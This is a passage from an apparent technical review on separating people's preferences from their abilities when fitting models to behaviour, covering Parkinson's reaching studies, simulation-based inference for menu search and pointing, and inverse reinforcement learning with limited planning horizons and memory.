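At matched speeds, the patients were as accurate as the others. The experiment had an 81% chance of detecting a group difference in average error as large as the typical difference between conditions, and a 98% chance of detecting the equivalent difference in scatter, though it could have missed smaller differences. But the patients needed more attempts to produce 20 valid movements. The gap widened in conditions that required more acceleration, and therefore more energy, and it was larger in patients with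 more severe symptoms. Fatigue did not explain the gap, since the patients did not get worse during a block compared with the others. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that patients can move at normal speed but are implicitly reluctant to, because they give effort more weight.

The accuracy result is good evidence against the explanation that fits Kira, although it conflicts with a graphics tablet experiment in which patients who moved as fast as healthy people scattered more. The conclusion about reluctance is weaker. Mazzoni and colleagues report that both groups seemed to have similar distributions of speeds, with no significant difference in the average or the spread. But the expected number of attempts is 20 divided by the share of movements in the required range, so patients with exactly the same distribution would have needed no more attempts than anyone else. The distributions must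 have differed, but by too little to detect with seven people per group.

A small difference in average speed is enough to change how many attempts people need. Suppose healthy people's speeds average 60 cm/s with a standard deviation of 10, and the required range is 57–77 cm/s. They would need about 35 attempts, while patients with an average of 56 cm/s and the same standard deviation would need about 45. Herz and Brown similarly object in *Moving, fast and slow* that a patient whose speeds are lower for any reason will still produce enough fast movements eventually, though they doubt that patients with severe symptoms could do so without medication.

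If patients are reluctant to move fast, better incentives should help. In *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed Induced by Threat of Shock*, the threat of a mild electric shock cut patients' movement times by 8–9%. This shows that they had some speed in reserve, but healthy people improved by 13–15%, so this reserve does not explain why patients are slower. The kind of incentive also seems to matter. In *The Effect of Motivation on Movement*, Shiner, Seymour and colleagues (2012) offered money for fast movements in some trials and a chance to avoid painful shocks in others. They suggest that patients respond poorly to rewards, while their response to threats is relatively intact.

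Herz and Brown also question whether slow movement saves energy. Holding an arm up uses energy for as long as the movement lasts, so very slow movements use more than normal ones. Patients also use more energy to walk than healthy people do, and they are slow to relax their grip, which wastes effort. Herz and Brown therefore propose that patients have difficulty switching between holding still and moving. This difficulty could act as an additional penalty that is missing from energy calculations.

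They describe an experiment in which Le Bouc and colleagues varied the payment for squeezing a handle. When the payment rose, patients without medication increased their peak force less than others did, and this reduced sensitivity to reward was associated with apathy. They also built up force more slowly for any given peak, whatever the payment, and this slowness was associated with bradykinesia. In the fitted model, a parameter for how the nervous system activates the muscles accounts for the slow build-up, so it looks like a limit on ability. The experiment provides stronger evidence than the reaching study because payment and force varied independently.

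Even so, Herz and Brown think that greater sensitivity to effort and a reduced ability to exert it would affect behaviour in the same way in most cases. The linear-quadratic model has the same ambiguity between weak muscles and dislike of effort. Herz and Brown lean towards inability because patients' movements become slower and smaller when they tap their fingers repeatedly. Reluctance alone would explain this only if patients disliked each tap more than the last.

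## Fitting by simulation: menu search and point-and-click tasks

The methods for movement data score a candidate set of parameters by calculating how probable the recorded movement is under those parameters. That calculation is infeasible in many tasks. When someone looks for a command in a menu, the only record may be the click time, not where they looked, what they remembered or why they stopped looking. The exact probability of the click time is a sum over everything the person might have done. With eight menu items, there are 32,768 possible sequences of five looks and more than a billion sequences of ten.

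Simulation avoids this sum. If a computer model of the person can produce click times, the observer can try different parameters until the simulated times resemble the real ones.

### Propose, simulate, compare

The search repeats five steps:

1. Propose values for the unknown parameters, such as the duration of each look.
2. Find the best policy for a person with those values, usually by reinforcement learning.
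3. Simulate that person on the same kind of trials as the real one.
4. Calculate the discrepancy, a number that measures how much the simulated record differs from the real one.
5. Use the discrepancies found so far to choose the next proposal.

Approximate Bayesian computation turns the results into probabilities. It starts from a prior, which says how plausible each value was before the data came in. If $\theta$ stands for the proposed parameters and $d_\theta$ for the discrepancy in one simulated run, the likelihood of $\theta$ is approximately

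$$P(d_\theta \le \varepsilon),$$

the chance that a run comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the real record. Multiplying this by the prior gives the posterior, which says how plausible each value is after the data. Since the method only needs a simulator, it can estimate reward weights and capability parameters in the same way.

The second step is slow, so researchers want to try as few proposals as possible. A common method, BOLFI, fits a smooth curve through the discrepancies measured so far and next tries the proposal whose predicted discrepancy minus its uncertainty is lowest. It would try a proposal with a predicted discrepancy of 0.7 ± 0.4 before one with 0.5 ± 0.1, because the first one's discrepancy might be as low as 0.3.

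The discrepancy also limits what the search can identify. If the discrepancy compared only looking times, no number of simulations would distinguish Ella from Finn, because they look for equally long in the timed choice.

### Menu search from click times

*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* applies this search to 21 people looking for items in eight-item menus. In the model, each look reveals how closely an item's meaning relates to the target. The simulated person can look at another item, select the one they are looking at, or declare that the target is absent. They lose reward as time passes and gain a large reward for the right answer.

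The researchers first estimated only the duration of a look. The model's original designers had taken 400 milliseconds from the literature, which gave an average search time of 1.49 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for people. The fitted value was 244 milliseconds, which gave an average of 0.93 seconds.

Two large errors had offset each other to produce that close match. The simulated person's searches were four to six times too long when the target was absent and too short when it was present. The researchers then fitted both conditions at once and added features to the model one at a time. The table shows the best estimates and the predicted search times.

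| Model | Look | Selection delay | Recall | Time, target absent | Time, target present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 ms | – | – | 1.50 s | 0.77 s |
| Adds a delay for selecting an item | 170 ms | 320 ms | – | 1.30 s | 1.00 s |
| Adds a chance of recalling the whole menu | 290 ms | 300 ms | 87% | 0.57 s | 0.98 s |
| Adds a chance of seeing neighbouring items | 280 ms | 290 ms | 69% | 0.64 s | 1.00 s |
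| Real people | | | | 0.49 s | 0.97 s |

Estimates of how long a look lasts ranged from 170 to 290 milliseconds on the same data, depending on what else the model contained. The estimated chance of recall fell from 87% to 69% when the model allowed people to see neighbouring items, since either ability can explain how someone finishes a search after one or two looks.

Eye-tracking data that were not used to fit the model support its later versions. People made 1.9 looks on average when the target was absent and 2.2 when it was present. The original model predicted 6.0 and 3.1, and the last version predicted 2.0 and 2.2. This is good evidence but not an independent test, because the researchers had consulted the eye-tracking data when deciding which features to add.

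The researchers also fitted the chances of recall and of seeing neighbours separately for each of five people, with everything else fixed. The estimates of recall ranged from 54% to 76%. The person with the lowest estimate looked more often when the target was absent (3.1 looks) than when it was present (2.7), and the researchers suggest that this person may have been unusually careful. Someone who hates being wrong might check a menu that they remember well. The model gave everyone the same reward for a right answer, so it could explain such checking only by a worse memory or narrower vision.

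Three repeated runs of policy training in the original model also produced different search patterns, probably because several strategies are almost equally good. Small differences in discrepancy can therefore come from the training run instead of the parameters.

### Inferring rewards from summaries

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, treat this as a general problem. Suppose we know how long someone's commute takes but not their route. Can we tell what kind of scenery they like? If $\xi$ is a possible route and $\sigma$ is the summary that the observer sees, then

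$$P(\sigma\,|\,\theta) = \sum_{\xi} P(\sigma\,|\,\xi)\,P(\xi\,|\,\theta).$$

The observer can calculate this sum exactly only if there are few possible routes. Otherwise they can simulate, say, 1,000 routes and average over those, or use approximate Bayesian computation.

They tested all three methods on a simulated agent that walks from the edge of a grid to its centre and dislikes some kinds of terrain more than others. The observer knows only where the agent started and how many steps it took. On grids small enough to compute the exact sum, the two approximations recovered the agent's dislikes about as accurately as the exact method did.

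In one example, the data determined the ratio of two dislikes well but left their sizes uncertain. Step counts can easily have this effect. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and a detour of four extra steps avoids a swamp, the agent takes the detour whenever the swamp's penalty is more than 0.4. Doubling a penalty that is already above 0.4 therefore doesn't change the step count.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski then returned to the menu data and calculated a full posterior for three parameters. Better recall or a shorter selection delay could offset a longer look, leaving the total time unchanged. The best estimates were 260 milliseconds for a look, 80% for recall and only 50 milliseconds for the selection delay, compared with about 300 in the earlier study.

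The eye movements suggest that the new delay is too short. When the target was present, the model made 3.1 eye movements on average, compared with 2.2 for people. At 260 milliseconds each, the 0.9 extra looks take 0.23 seconds, about as much time as the missing delay. The predicted search time of 0.98 seconds was still almost exactly right.

They also point out that the duration of a look can count as a parameter of the reward, because the simulated person loses reward for every millisecond. Someone whose looks take 300 milliseconds, but who loses 1.5 times as much reward per second, loses the same amount per look as someone whose looks take 450 milliseconds. If only looks reduce the reward, both will plan the same searches. An observer can tell them apart by timing their searches, but only if the observer knows or can infer how many looks they made.

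### Separate tests of ability

A fit to click times cannot show whether the estimated abilities are correct, because nobody knows the true ones. Moon, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation*, therefore measured people's abilities in separate tests. Twenty people, with an average age of 30, took three tests on the first day:

- **Perceptual noise:** they saw two moving patterns and said which was faster.
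- **Clock precision:** they pressed a button while a moving line was inside a marked zone.
- **Motor noise:** they moved a cursor to a point after the cursor and the point had both disappeared. The scatter of their endpoints showed how noisy their movements were.

On the second day they clicked moving targets of various sizes and speeds. Each person did four blocks of 200 trials under each of three instructions: be accurate, be fast, or be both. A trial ended with the first click, whether it hit or missed.

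The model describes how a person estimates the target's position and speed, plans a movement towards where the target will be, and times the click. Every tenth of a second, the simulated person decides whether to click and how far ahead to plan, from 0.1 to 2.5 seconds. A log of cursor movements does not include the perceived position or how far ahead the person plans, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not use it.

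Training this model for a single set of parameters took about two days. Moon and colleagues instead trained one neural network for all reward weights in a chosen range, giving it the weights as extra inputs. Trying 100 proposals with this network took about four hours. They compared it with seven models trained separately, each with different weights, and it reproduced those models' hit rates and times well, with $R^2$ values of 0.91 and 0.93.

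They trained more networks in the same way, one for each instruction, to cover different abilities. No single network covered both rewards and abilities, so they could not estimate the two together. They first fitted reward weights to the whole group, with abilities fixed at the average measured values. Then they fixed those weights and estimated each person's abilities.

### What the reward weights show

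The weight for a miss was always −1. The table gives the other fitted weights along with people's results.

| Instruction | Hits | Time per trial | Weight for a hit | Weight for effort | Weight for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 52.1% | 1.30 s | 6.08 | −4.46 | −3.19 |
| Be both | 44.4% | 0.77 s | 3.10 | −4.19 | −11.82 |
| Be fast | 39.2% | 0.64 s | 2.50 | −2.64 | −12.00 |

The overall direction of the estimates is plausible. The difference in reward between a hit and a miss is the weight for a hit plus 1. Dividing this by the weight for time values a hit at about 2.2 seconds when people were trying to be accurate, 0.35 seconds when they were trying to be both accurate and fast, and 0.29 seconds when they were trying to be fast.

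But 0.29 seconds is the smallest value the search could return. The search covered weights from 2.5 to 40 for a hit and from −12 to −0.75 for time, and the estimates for the speed instruction are at the edge of both ranges. People may have cared even less about hitting, and a wider search might have fitted their behaviour better.

The weight for effort is harder to interpret. It fell from 4.46 under the accuracy instruction to 2.64 under the speed instruction, which Moon and colleagues take to mean that people were willing to work harder when told to be fast. But fixing the weight for a miss does not fix the scale of the other weights. In an earlier example, a person keen to hit a target could behave exactly like an impatient one. The same happens here if every trial ends in a click, because adding a constant to the rewards for both hits and misses has the same effect as changing the penalty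 for time.

With a decision every 0.1 seconds and the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, weights of 4.65 for a hit, −4.26 for effort and −19.0 for time produce the same behaviour as the fitted weights for the speed instruction, because they only multiply the total reward of every possible trial by 1.61 and add a constant. Under these weights, people mind effort almost as much when trying to be fast as when trying to be accurate. The search could not have found them because the time weight of −19.0 is outside its range.

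### How well the estimated abilities match the tests

To estimate abilities, the researchers compared the result of each click and the path of the cursor with the simulation, using 900 trials from each person. The $R^2$ between these estimates and the separate tests was 0.50 for perceptual noise, 0.62 for clock precision and 0.01 for motor noise. These figures are uncertain because there were only 20 people. For perceptual noise, a 95% interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.77.

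The fitting probably failed for motor noise because people's measured motor noise was unrelated to how often they hit the target or how long they took, and changing it in the simulation hardly affected the best policy. The 20 people may have differed too little in motor noise for their clicking to reveal the differences.

The other two results are encouraging, but hit rates alone contain much of the same information. People with noisier perception or a less precise clock hit fewer targets, with correlations of −0.60 and −0.72. Predicting each parameter from hit rate with a straight line would therefore give an $R^2$ of 0.36 for perceptual noise and 0.52 for clock precision. Fitting that line requires everyone's test results, while the simulation made only partial use of them.

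Moon and colleagues used the test results partly to narrow the search. In the tests, people with noisier perception also tended to have less precise clocks, with a correlation of 0.64. Moon and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship and searched only clock values near it. Even if the clicks had contained information only about perceptual noise, the estimates of clock precision would then have correlated with the tests at about 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45, an $R^2$ of 0.2. The link therefore cannot account for all of the observed $R^2$ of 0.62. If the clicks had contained information only about clock precision, the same calculation gives an $R^2$ of 0.26 for perceptual noise, about half of the observed value. Both calculations assume that the errors in the first estimate are unrelated to the second ability.

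In the tests, two people had perceptual noise so high (0.73 and 1.19) that the simulated person could not learn a stable policy. The researchers lowered both values to 0.415, the upper limit of the search.

### When a difference in reward looks like a difference in ability

The model was fitted with the same reward weights for everyone, which is the most important limitation for separating ability from preference. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that people's weights may differ and may change during the session, which could distort the estimated abilities.

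In the timed choice, suppose the observer assumes a right answer is worth five seconds to everybody. Nora has a perceptual speed of 2, but a right answer is worth only 2.5 seconds to her, so she makes errors 20% of the time. The observer would conclude from her errors that her perceptual speed is 1. Her looking time could reveal the mistake, because someone with a speed of 1 should look for 0.92 seconds and she looks for 0.46. But if the model has only ability parameters to adjust, the search will settle on the abilities that best fit her times and errors, even though none fits well.

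The separate tests only partly solve this problem. Someone who does badly in the clicking task only because they dislike it should do better on the tests than their estimated abilities predict. But someone who makes little effort on both days will do badly on the task and the tests, so the estimates will match the test results. General differences in effort between people could also explain part of the correlation between perceptual noise and clock precision, which Moon and colleagues attribute to working memory.

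Moon and colleagues note that the tests may also measure something slightly different from what the clicking task requires. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) gives reason for this concern. It fitted its model to pointing movements and found that the best value for motor noise differed clearly between users, but it also differed between easy and difficult targets. A fixed limit should not change with the target, so the fitted noise probably includes some of the person's strategy or some error in the model.

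### Doing the simulations in advance

Even with a network that covers all the parameter values, the search took 1.5 hours for each person. Amortised inference does the simulations once, before anyone's data arrive:

1. Draw many sets of parameters from the prior and simulate a record for each.
2. Train a neural network to work backwards from each record to the parameters that produced it.
3. Give the trained network a real person's record.

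Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, trained networks that return a distribution instead of a single estimate. The networks turn random numbers from a bell curve into sets of parameters that are plausible given the record. If two parameters can compensate for each other, the output of a well-trained network should show it. For Ella's record, the parameter sets should spread along the combinations of perceptual speed, preference and motor delay that fit it, and the prior would determine where they cluster.

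For menu search, fitting one dataset took about 10 milliseconds instead of 37 hours. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen et al., 2023) uses a related fast approximation so that an AI assistant can fit a model of the user while the user is still searching a menu.

Moon and colleagues tested their networks on 100 simulated people for each of three tasks. For pointing, they also used data from the 20 people in the 2022 study. The table gives the $R^2$ between the estimates and either the true values or the separate tests.

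| Task | Parameter | Simulated people | Real people's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu search | Duration of a look | 0.74 | |
| | Selection delay | 0.87 | |
| | Recall | 0.82 | |
| | Seeing neighbouring items | 0.33 | |
| Pointing | Perceptual noise | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| | Motor noise | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| | Clock precision | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| | Longest planning distance | 0.96 | |
| Typing | Noticing errors without looking at the text | 0.82 | |
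| | Speed–accuracy bias | 0.71 | |
| | Finger control | 0.96 | |

Perceptual noise had one of the best results in simulation but the worst in real people. The simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumed, so their results show only that clicking data could reveal perceptual noise if the model were right.

The results for real people also differed greatly from those of the 2022 study, although both studies used the same people, clicks and basic model. $R^2$ fell from 0.50 to 0.23 for perceptual noise and rose from 0.01 to 0.37 for motor noise. The later study gave perceptual noise and clock precision separate priors instead of linking them, which may explain part of the fall. It also estimated a fourth parameter and used a different inference method, so the cause is uncertain.

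Low recovery in simulation can result from the inference method even when the data are informative. The supplementary material for *Amortized Inference with User Simulations* describes a simpler network that returns only one best estimate. It recovered motor noise with an $R^2$ of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the full network, so at least part of the difficulty came from the full network.

The researchers also simulated clicking with each person's measured abilities and compared the results with real clicks. The fitted abilities gave the most accurate predictions on five of nine measures. With the measured abilities, the predicted average distance of clicks from the target's centre was off by about half the target's radius, and with the fitted ones the error almost disappeared. These better predictions don't show whether the fitted values are closer to the abilities people use when clicking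 or make up for mistakes in the model, including the assumption that everyone wants the same thing.

### Preference in typing data

The typing study is the only one of the three that estimated something close to a preference, a speed–accuracy bias that describes how a person balances fast finger movements against accurate ones. Moon and colleagues estimated this bias and two abilities for 1,057 people who had typed sentences on their phones. The fits took 20 seconds in total.

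Finger control was slightly worse in older people, with a correlation of 0.18. The speed–accuracy bias had no significant relationship with age. This seems to conflict with the finding that older people are more cautious in simple decisions, but the typing data were too limited to settle the question. In simulations, 16 sentences were enough to estimate finger control almost as well as possible, while estimating the bias took 128. Participants typed only 13.5 sentences on average, so the study could easily have missed an age difference in preference while detecting one in ability.

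Estimates of the bias also depended heavily on the prior. A network trained and tested on people drawn from the same prior had an $R^2$ of 0.71 to 0.77, but one trained on a flat prior and tested on people drawn from a prior based on the literature had an $R^2$ of only 0.10. For finger control, $R^2$ was still 0.89 after the same change.

### Fitting both for each person

In 2022, Moon and colleagues proposed, as a next step, estimating each person's rewards and abilities together. They expected this to be hard because one network would have to learn good behaviour for many more combinations of parameters.

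Several later studies did not do this with real people. Keurulainen and colleagues estimated three limits and a preference together from trials that their network selected, but only for simulated people. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers a user's cognitive limits as the user acts, but also tests this only in simulation. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) compares its model with real users, but adjusts the model's preferences by hand until it clicks and misclicks about as often as people do.

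The earlier *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks* (2021) estimates both motor variability and the cost of errors for individual people, using real data from a puck task and a bag-throwing task. It shows detailed results for two people in each. It takes their perceptual noise from the original experiments, so any error in that value would affect the other estimates. For example, if someone's responses scatter by 5 cm and the observer assumes that perception contributes 3 cm, the observer will attribute 4 cm to motor noise, because the squares add (3² + 4² = 5²). If perception really contributes 4 cm, motor noise contributes only 3 cm.

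*Modeling Visually-Guided Aim-and-Shoot Behavior in First-Person Shooters* (2025) comes closest to a joint fit among work since 2022. It uses amortised inference to fit a model to 20 players of shooting games, half of them professionals. The model reproduced several key measures of their play better than a baseline did, and its parameters suggest that professionals differ from the others in cognitive or motivational characteristics. An observer of Anna and Ben would want to make the same comparison. But a good match to behaviour is weak evidence that the model has separated skill from motivation correctly, since in the pointing study the parameters that best predicted clicks often disagreed with the separate tests.

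The public data from the 2022 study would allow a stronger test. Each of the 20 people worked under all three instructions, so a researcher could fit each person's rewards and abilities separately for each instruction. If the model separates rewards from abilities correctly, a person's reward weights should change with the instruction while their estimated perceptual noise and clock precision stay the same.

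## Fitting agents with limited planning or memory

The limits fitted so far were on seeing, moving and timing. People also differ in how far ahead they can plan and how much they remember, and a short planning horizon is especially easy to mistake for a preference.

Suppose a maze has a small prize worth 1 two steps away, and a large prize worth 2 six steps away in the other direction. Oscar has a discount factor of 0.7 per step, so the small prize is worth 0.49 to him now and the large one only 0.24, and he takes the small one. Petra doesn't discount, but she looks only five steps ahead, so she doesn't see the large prize and also takes the small one. Telling them both about the large prize would change Petra's choice but not Oscar's.

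Their single choice fits any discount factor below 0.84, or any horizon from two to five steps. Other versions of the maze distinguish between the two explanations. The table also includes Quinn, who discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $1/(1+0.4t)$ times as much as an immediate one.

| | Prizes at 2 and 6 steps | Prizes at 1 and 5 steps | Prizes at 2 and 6 steps, large one worth 5 |
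|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | Small | Small | Large |
| Petra | Small | Large | Small |
| Quinn | Large | Small | Large |

Moving both prizes one step closer multiplies their values to Oscar by the same factor, so his choice never changes. The move brings the large prize within Petra's planning horizon, so she switches to it. Quinn switches from the large prize to the small one, because hyperbolic discounting is steepest for the near future.

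*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) treats a horizon like Petra's as a discount function that gives full weight to everything within $n$ steps and none to anything later. Only exponential discounting guarantees that a person's preferences won't change as time passes. A preference reversal therefore rules out exponential discounting, and its direction can help to tell a short horizon from hyperbolic discounting.

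Reversals also involve another ability, foreseeing one's own change of mind. In an example by Skalse and Abate, a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 a step later, and the benefit of 30 comes a step after that. If outcomes $t$ steps away are weighted by $1/(1+t)$, the whole plan is worth $-1-8+10=1$ at the start. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth $-16+15=-1$, so they would rather go home. A naïve person buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy. An observer who sees someone decline the membership can't tell whether they dislike exercise or foresee that they wouldn't go.

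Some ambiguity remains even when the horizon is known. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any task that is certain to end, for every reward there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but predicts different behaviour under a different discount function. This holds whenever the two discount functions give the next step different weights. Horizons of five and ten steps both give it full weight, and for such pairs the proof shows only that the problem arises in some tasks. An assistant that planned further ahead on Petra's behalf would need to predict behaviour under a different discount function. As before, a short list of sensible features could remove much of the ambiguity.

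### Discount factors that stand in for horizons

Much of the literature uses the discount factor to represent the planning horizon. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. They show that if the observer assumes the wrong factors, there may be no reward that fits, or exactly one (up to a constant), which can be wrong. In their tests with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the data may identify both the reward and the discount factors in practice. But the model assumes that every expert discounts exponentially, so it would have to describe an expert with a limited ability to plan as impatient.

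A fitted discount factor can also reflect other features of the situation. Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted reward weights and a discount factor together to the foraging of wild vervet monkeys. Monkeys foraging alone were estimated to be farsighted and interested only in their preferred food. In competition, how much they valued the future depended on their social rank. Zheng's model includes the competitor's likely moves, but a monkey that overestimates its rival would still look impatient, because a constant risk of losing the food acts like a lower discount factor. Zheng also found that the fitting objective is neither convex nor concave in the parameters, so a search can settle on a local optimum.

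A short horizon may fit well because of the amount of data more than because of how far the person plans. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better estimates of the reward. A short horizon restricts the policies the method can consider, which prevents it from fitting chance patterns in a small data set. They recommend learning the horizon and the reward jointly, but a horizon chosen to avoid overfitting doesn't measure how far anyone can plan.

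### Planning until the budget runs out

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use a separate parameter for planning. In their motivating example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to the orange star when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A limit on search can explain this change, but discounting can't, because the stars and the lengths of the best routes are the same in both mazes. Jacob and colleagues point out that this agent might need only a hint to move right at the start.

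Their model requires an *anytime algorithm*, meaning one that can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer. Before each action, agent $i$ draws a budget $b$ from its own distribution $p_i$, runs the algorithm for $b$ steps and acts on the result. The observer never sees the budget, so the probability of an action is a sum over all the budgets the agent might have had:

$$P(a\,|\,s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi_w(a\,|\,s,b).$$

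An algorithm that runs for 20 steps also produces its answers for 1 to 19 steps, so computing the whole sum takes no longer than computing the last term. An optimiser then searches for the agents' shared reward weights $w$ and the budget distributions that together make the recorded actions most probable.

Suppose each unit of budget lets a person see one step further, and they always go for the large prize if they see it. If they head for a large prize six steps away on 70% of their visits, the model estimates that their budget is six or more on 70% of visits. Their choices when the prize is at other distances are used to estimate the rest of the budget distribution.

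Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves to look ahead, and judged the positions it could reach by a rule of thumb based on the distance to each exit, ignoring walls. The fitted model recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20% and showed no significant difference between agents with different budgets. It is a weak baseline, since picking one of the four directions at random would be right 25% of the time.

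Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. If so, the method recovered the agents' limits better than their preferences, even though it was given the search algorithm and the rule of thumb. Neither model includes a discount factor, so both would have to account for Oscar's behaviour in some other way.

### Budgets in conversation and chess

The second experiment used 46,994 rounds of a game between human players. A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them, and a listener has to click on the right one. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the partner. A speaker with a budget of zero calls a purple patch "purple". A speaker with a budget of one considers how a literal-minded listener would interpret that word, and may say "blue" if another patch is a more typical purple.

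Inferred budgets hardly improved the model's guesses about which colour the speaker meant. With a separate budget distribution for each level of player skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a purely literal one. With separate distributions for easy, medium and hard rounds, it scored 82.7%, lower than both. The evidence for the budgets comes from how they varied with skill and difficulty. The model described the weakest players as entirely literal and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal and non-literal speakers, and only the hardest rounds required non-literal speakers. Because a literal description usually works in easy rounds, reasoning further would often lead to the same words, so the result for difficulty does not show that people have smaller budgets in those rounds.

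For chess, the budget is the number of positions a player adds to a tree of possible continuations. Jacob and colleagues used about 6 million moves from human games to estimate how people usually move and how good each position is. They then kept these estimates fixed while fitting budgets to about 75,000 moves with known ratings and time controls.

| Model | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Usual moves only, no search | 42.1% |
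| Search with a fixed budget of 100 | 43.6% |
| Budget depends on the player's rating | 44.2% |
| Budget depends on the opponent's rating | 44.2% |
| Budget depends on the time control | 44.2% |

Fitting a different search parameter, which controls how closely the search follows the usual moves, gave 43.6% to 43.8%. The differences are small, but the inferred budgets changed sensibly, rising with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, from "ultra-bullet" games to classical ones.

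Part of the budget's rise with opponent strength may come from pairing, since strong players tend to meet strong opponents. But Jacob and colleagues expect people to plan for longer against a strong opponent, so the budget partly reflects a choice of effort, like Jonas's in the timed choice, as well as capability. The experiment also used the same fixed position values for everyone instead of estimating what each player wanted, so a player who cared more about finishing quickly than about winning would look like one who couldn't calculate.

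### Foresight that changes with the situation

A driver may plan carefully on an empty road but react only to the nearest car on a busy one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows planning depth to vary with the situation. The method builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish a person's actions from simulated ones while training a policy to earn that reward.

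Their method has two stages. The first learns one reward for each person, along with several policies that pursue it at different depths. A policy of depth $h$ adds up the reward over $h$ steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. The second stage freezes the reward and the policies and learns how to mix them in each state:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\,|\,s) = \sum_h p(h\,|\,s)\,\pi^h(a\,|\,s).$$

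The method therefore first uses a fixed preference to explain as much of the behaviour as possible, then uses planning depth to explain changes between situations.

Kim and colleagues applied it to 52 people crossing roads in a simulator within 30 seconds, with planning depths of 2 to 10 steps. They also applied it to 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, with depths of 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds). The table gives the share of actions each model predicted correctly in episodes not used to fit it.

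| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting planning depth vary with the state improved accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points over a fixed mixture of depths. Direct imitation was more accurate still without any theory of planning, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that people plan this way.

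Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian task into ten situations by location and closeness of cars. People waited more often than they moved forward in six of these situations, but the learned reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten. The method thus attributes much of the waiting to planning rather than to a preference for standing still. The standard method, which has no depth limit, also learned a reward that favoured moving forward in all ten, so this separation of planning from preference does not depend on assuming limited foresight.

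### What the fitted depth means

Kim and colleagues prove that cutting off the reward after $h$ steps is never the same as exponential discounting, because exponential weights shrink but never reach zero. The difference can be too small to notice in a finite record. For example, with a discount factor of 0.7, a reward ten steps away keeps only 3% of its value. All their policies use a discount factor of 0.99, so the model could fit a much more impatient person's behaviour only with a different reward or a shallower planning depth.

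The depth also reflects foresight less than its name suggests. If the learned estimate of later rewards were exact, the expected advantage of each action would be the same at every depth, so depth would not affect the model. Policies at different depths differ because the estimate comes from limited experience. Similarly, if Petra knew from earlier visits that the left corridor usually leads to something good, she could walk towards the large prize without seeing it.

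When a car was close, the pedestrian policies with planning depths of 2 and 3 waited 35% to 42% of the time, while those with depths of 5 and 10 waited only 22% to 25%. Fitting a depth to someone who waits near cars will therefore tend to give a shallow estimate, although waiting for a car to pass can also be far-sighted.

To test how well the data determine the depths, Kim and colleagues simulated people from their fitted models and refitted the mixtures. Estimates of the *depth shift*, the change in average depth near a vehicle, had a rank correlation with the true values of 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.72 to 0.84 for drivers across three training runs. For *depth variability*, which measures how strongly the depth depends on the situation, the rank correlation for pedestrians was only 0.59. When the researchers simulated pedestrians whose mixture was the same in every situation, the true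 variability was zero but the typical estimate was 0.25, compared with a typical true value of 0.43 in the original simulation.

These tests kept the reward and the policies fixed, so they show how well the method recovers depth when preference is known, but not whether it can separate depth from preference. Kim and colleagues do not treat the reward as identifiable. They also warn that a person whose choices only become noisier near vehicles could appear to change depth.

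The link to personality is tentative. More anxious pedestrians had lower depth variability, with a correlation of −0.30, but simulated pedestrians with no variability gave −0.24. More impulsive drivers had larger depth shifts, with a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for task scores, but the depth shifts from different training runs on the same drivers' data correlated at only about 0.2. The researchers propose putting the same person under time pressure, which should reduce their measured foresight if the measure is right.

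### Forgetting

A person who has seen the large prize may still miss it if they forget where it was. *More Than Irrational* models this with a T-shaped maze. An agent starts in a hallway above a room that contains an object. The reward is at the end of the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability $\theta$.

The best behaviour changes recognisably with $\theta$. With perfect memory, the agent looks once and walks straight to the right arm. At $\theta=0.4$ it stays to collect several memories, because a single memory survives three steps only 22% of the time, while at least one of four survives 62% of the time. At $\theta=0.7$ the agent often forgets on the way and goes back to check. At $\theta=1$ it guesses without looking.

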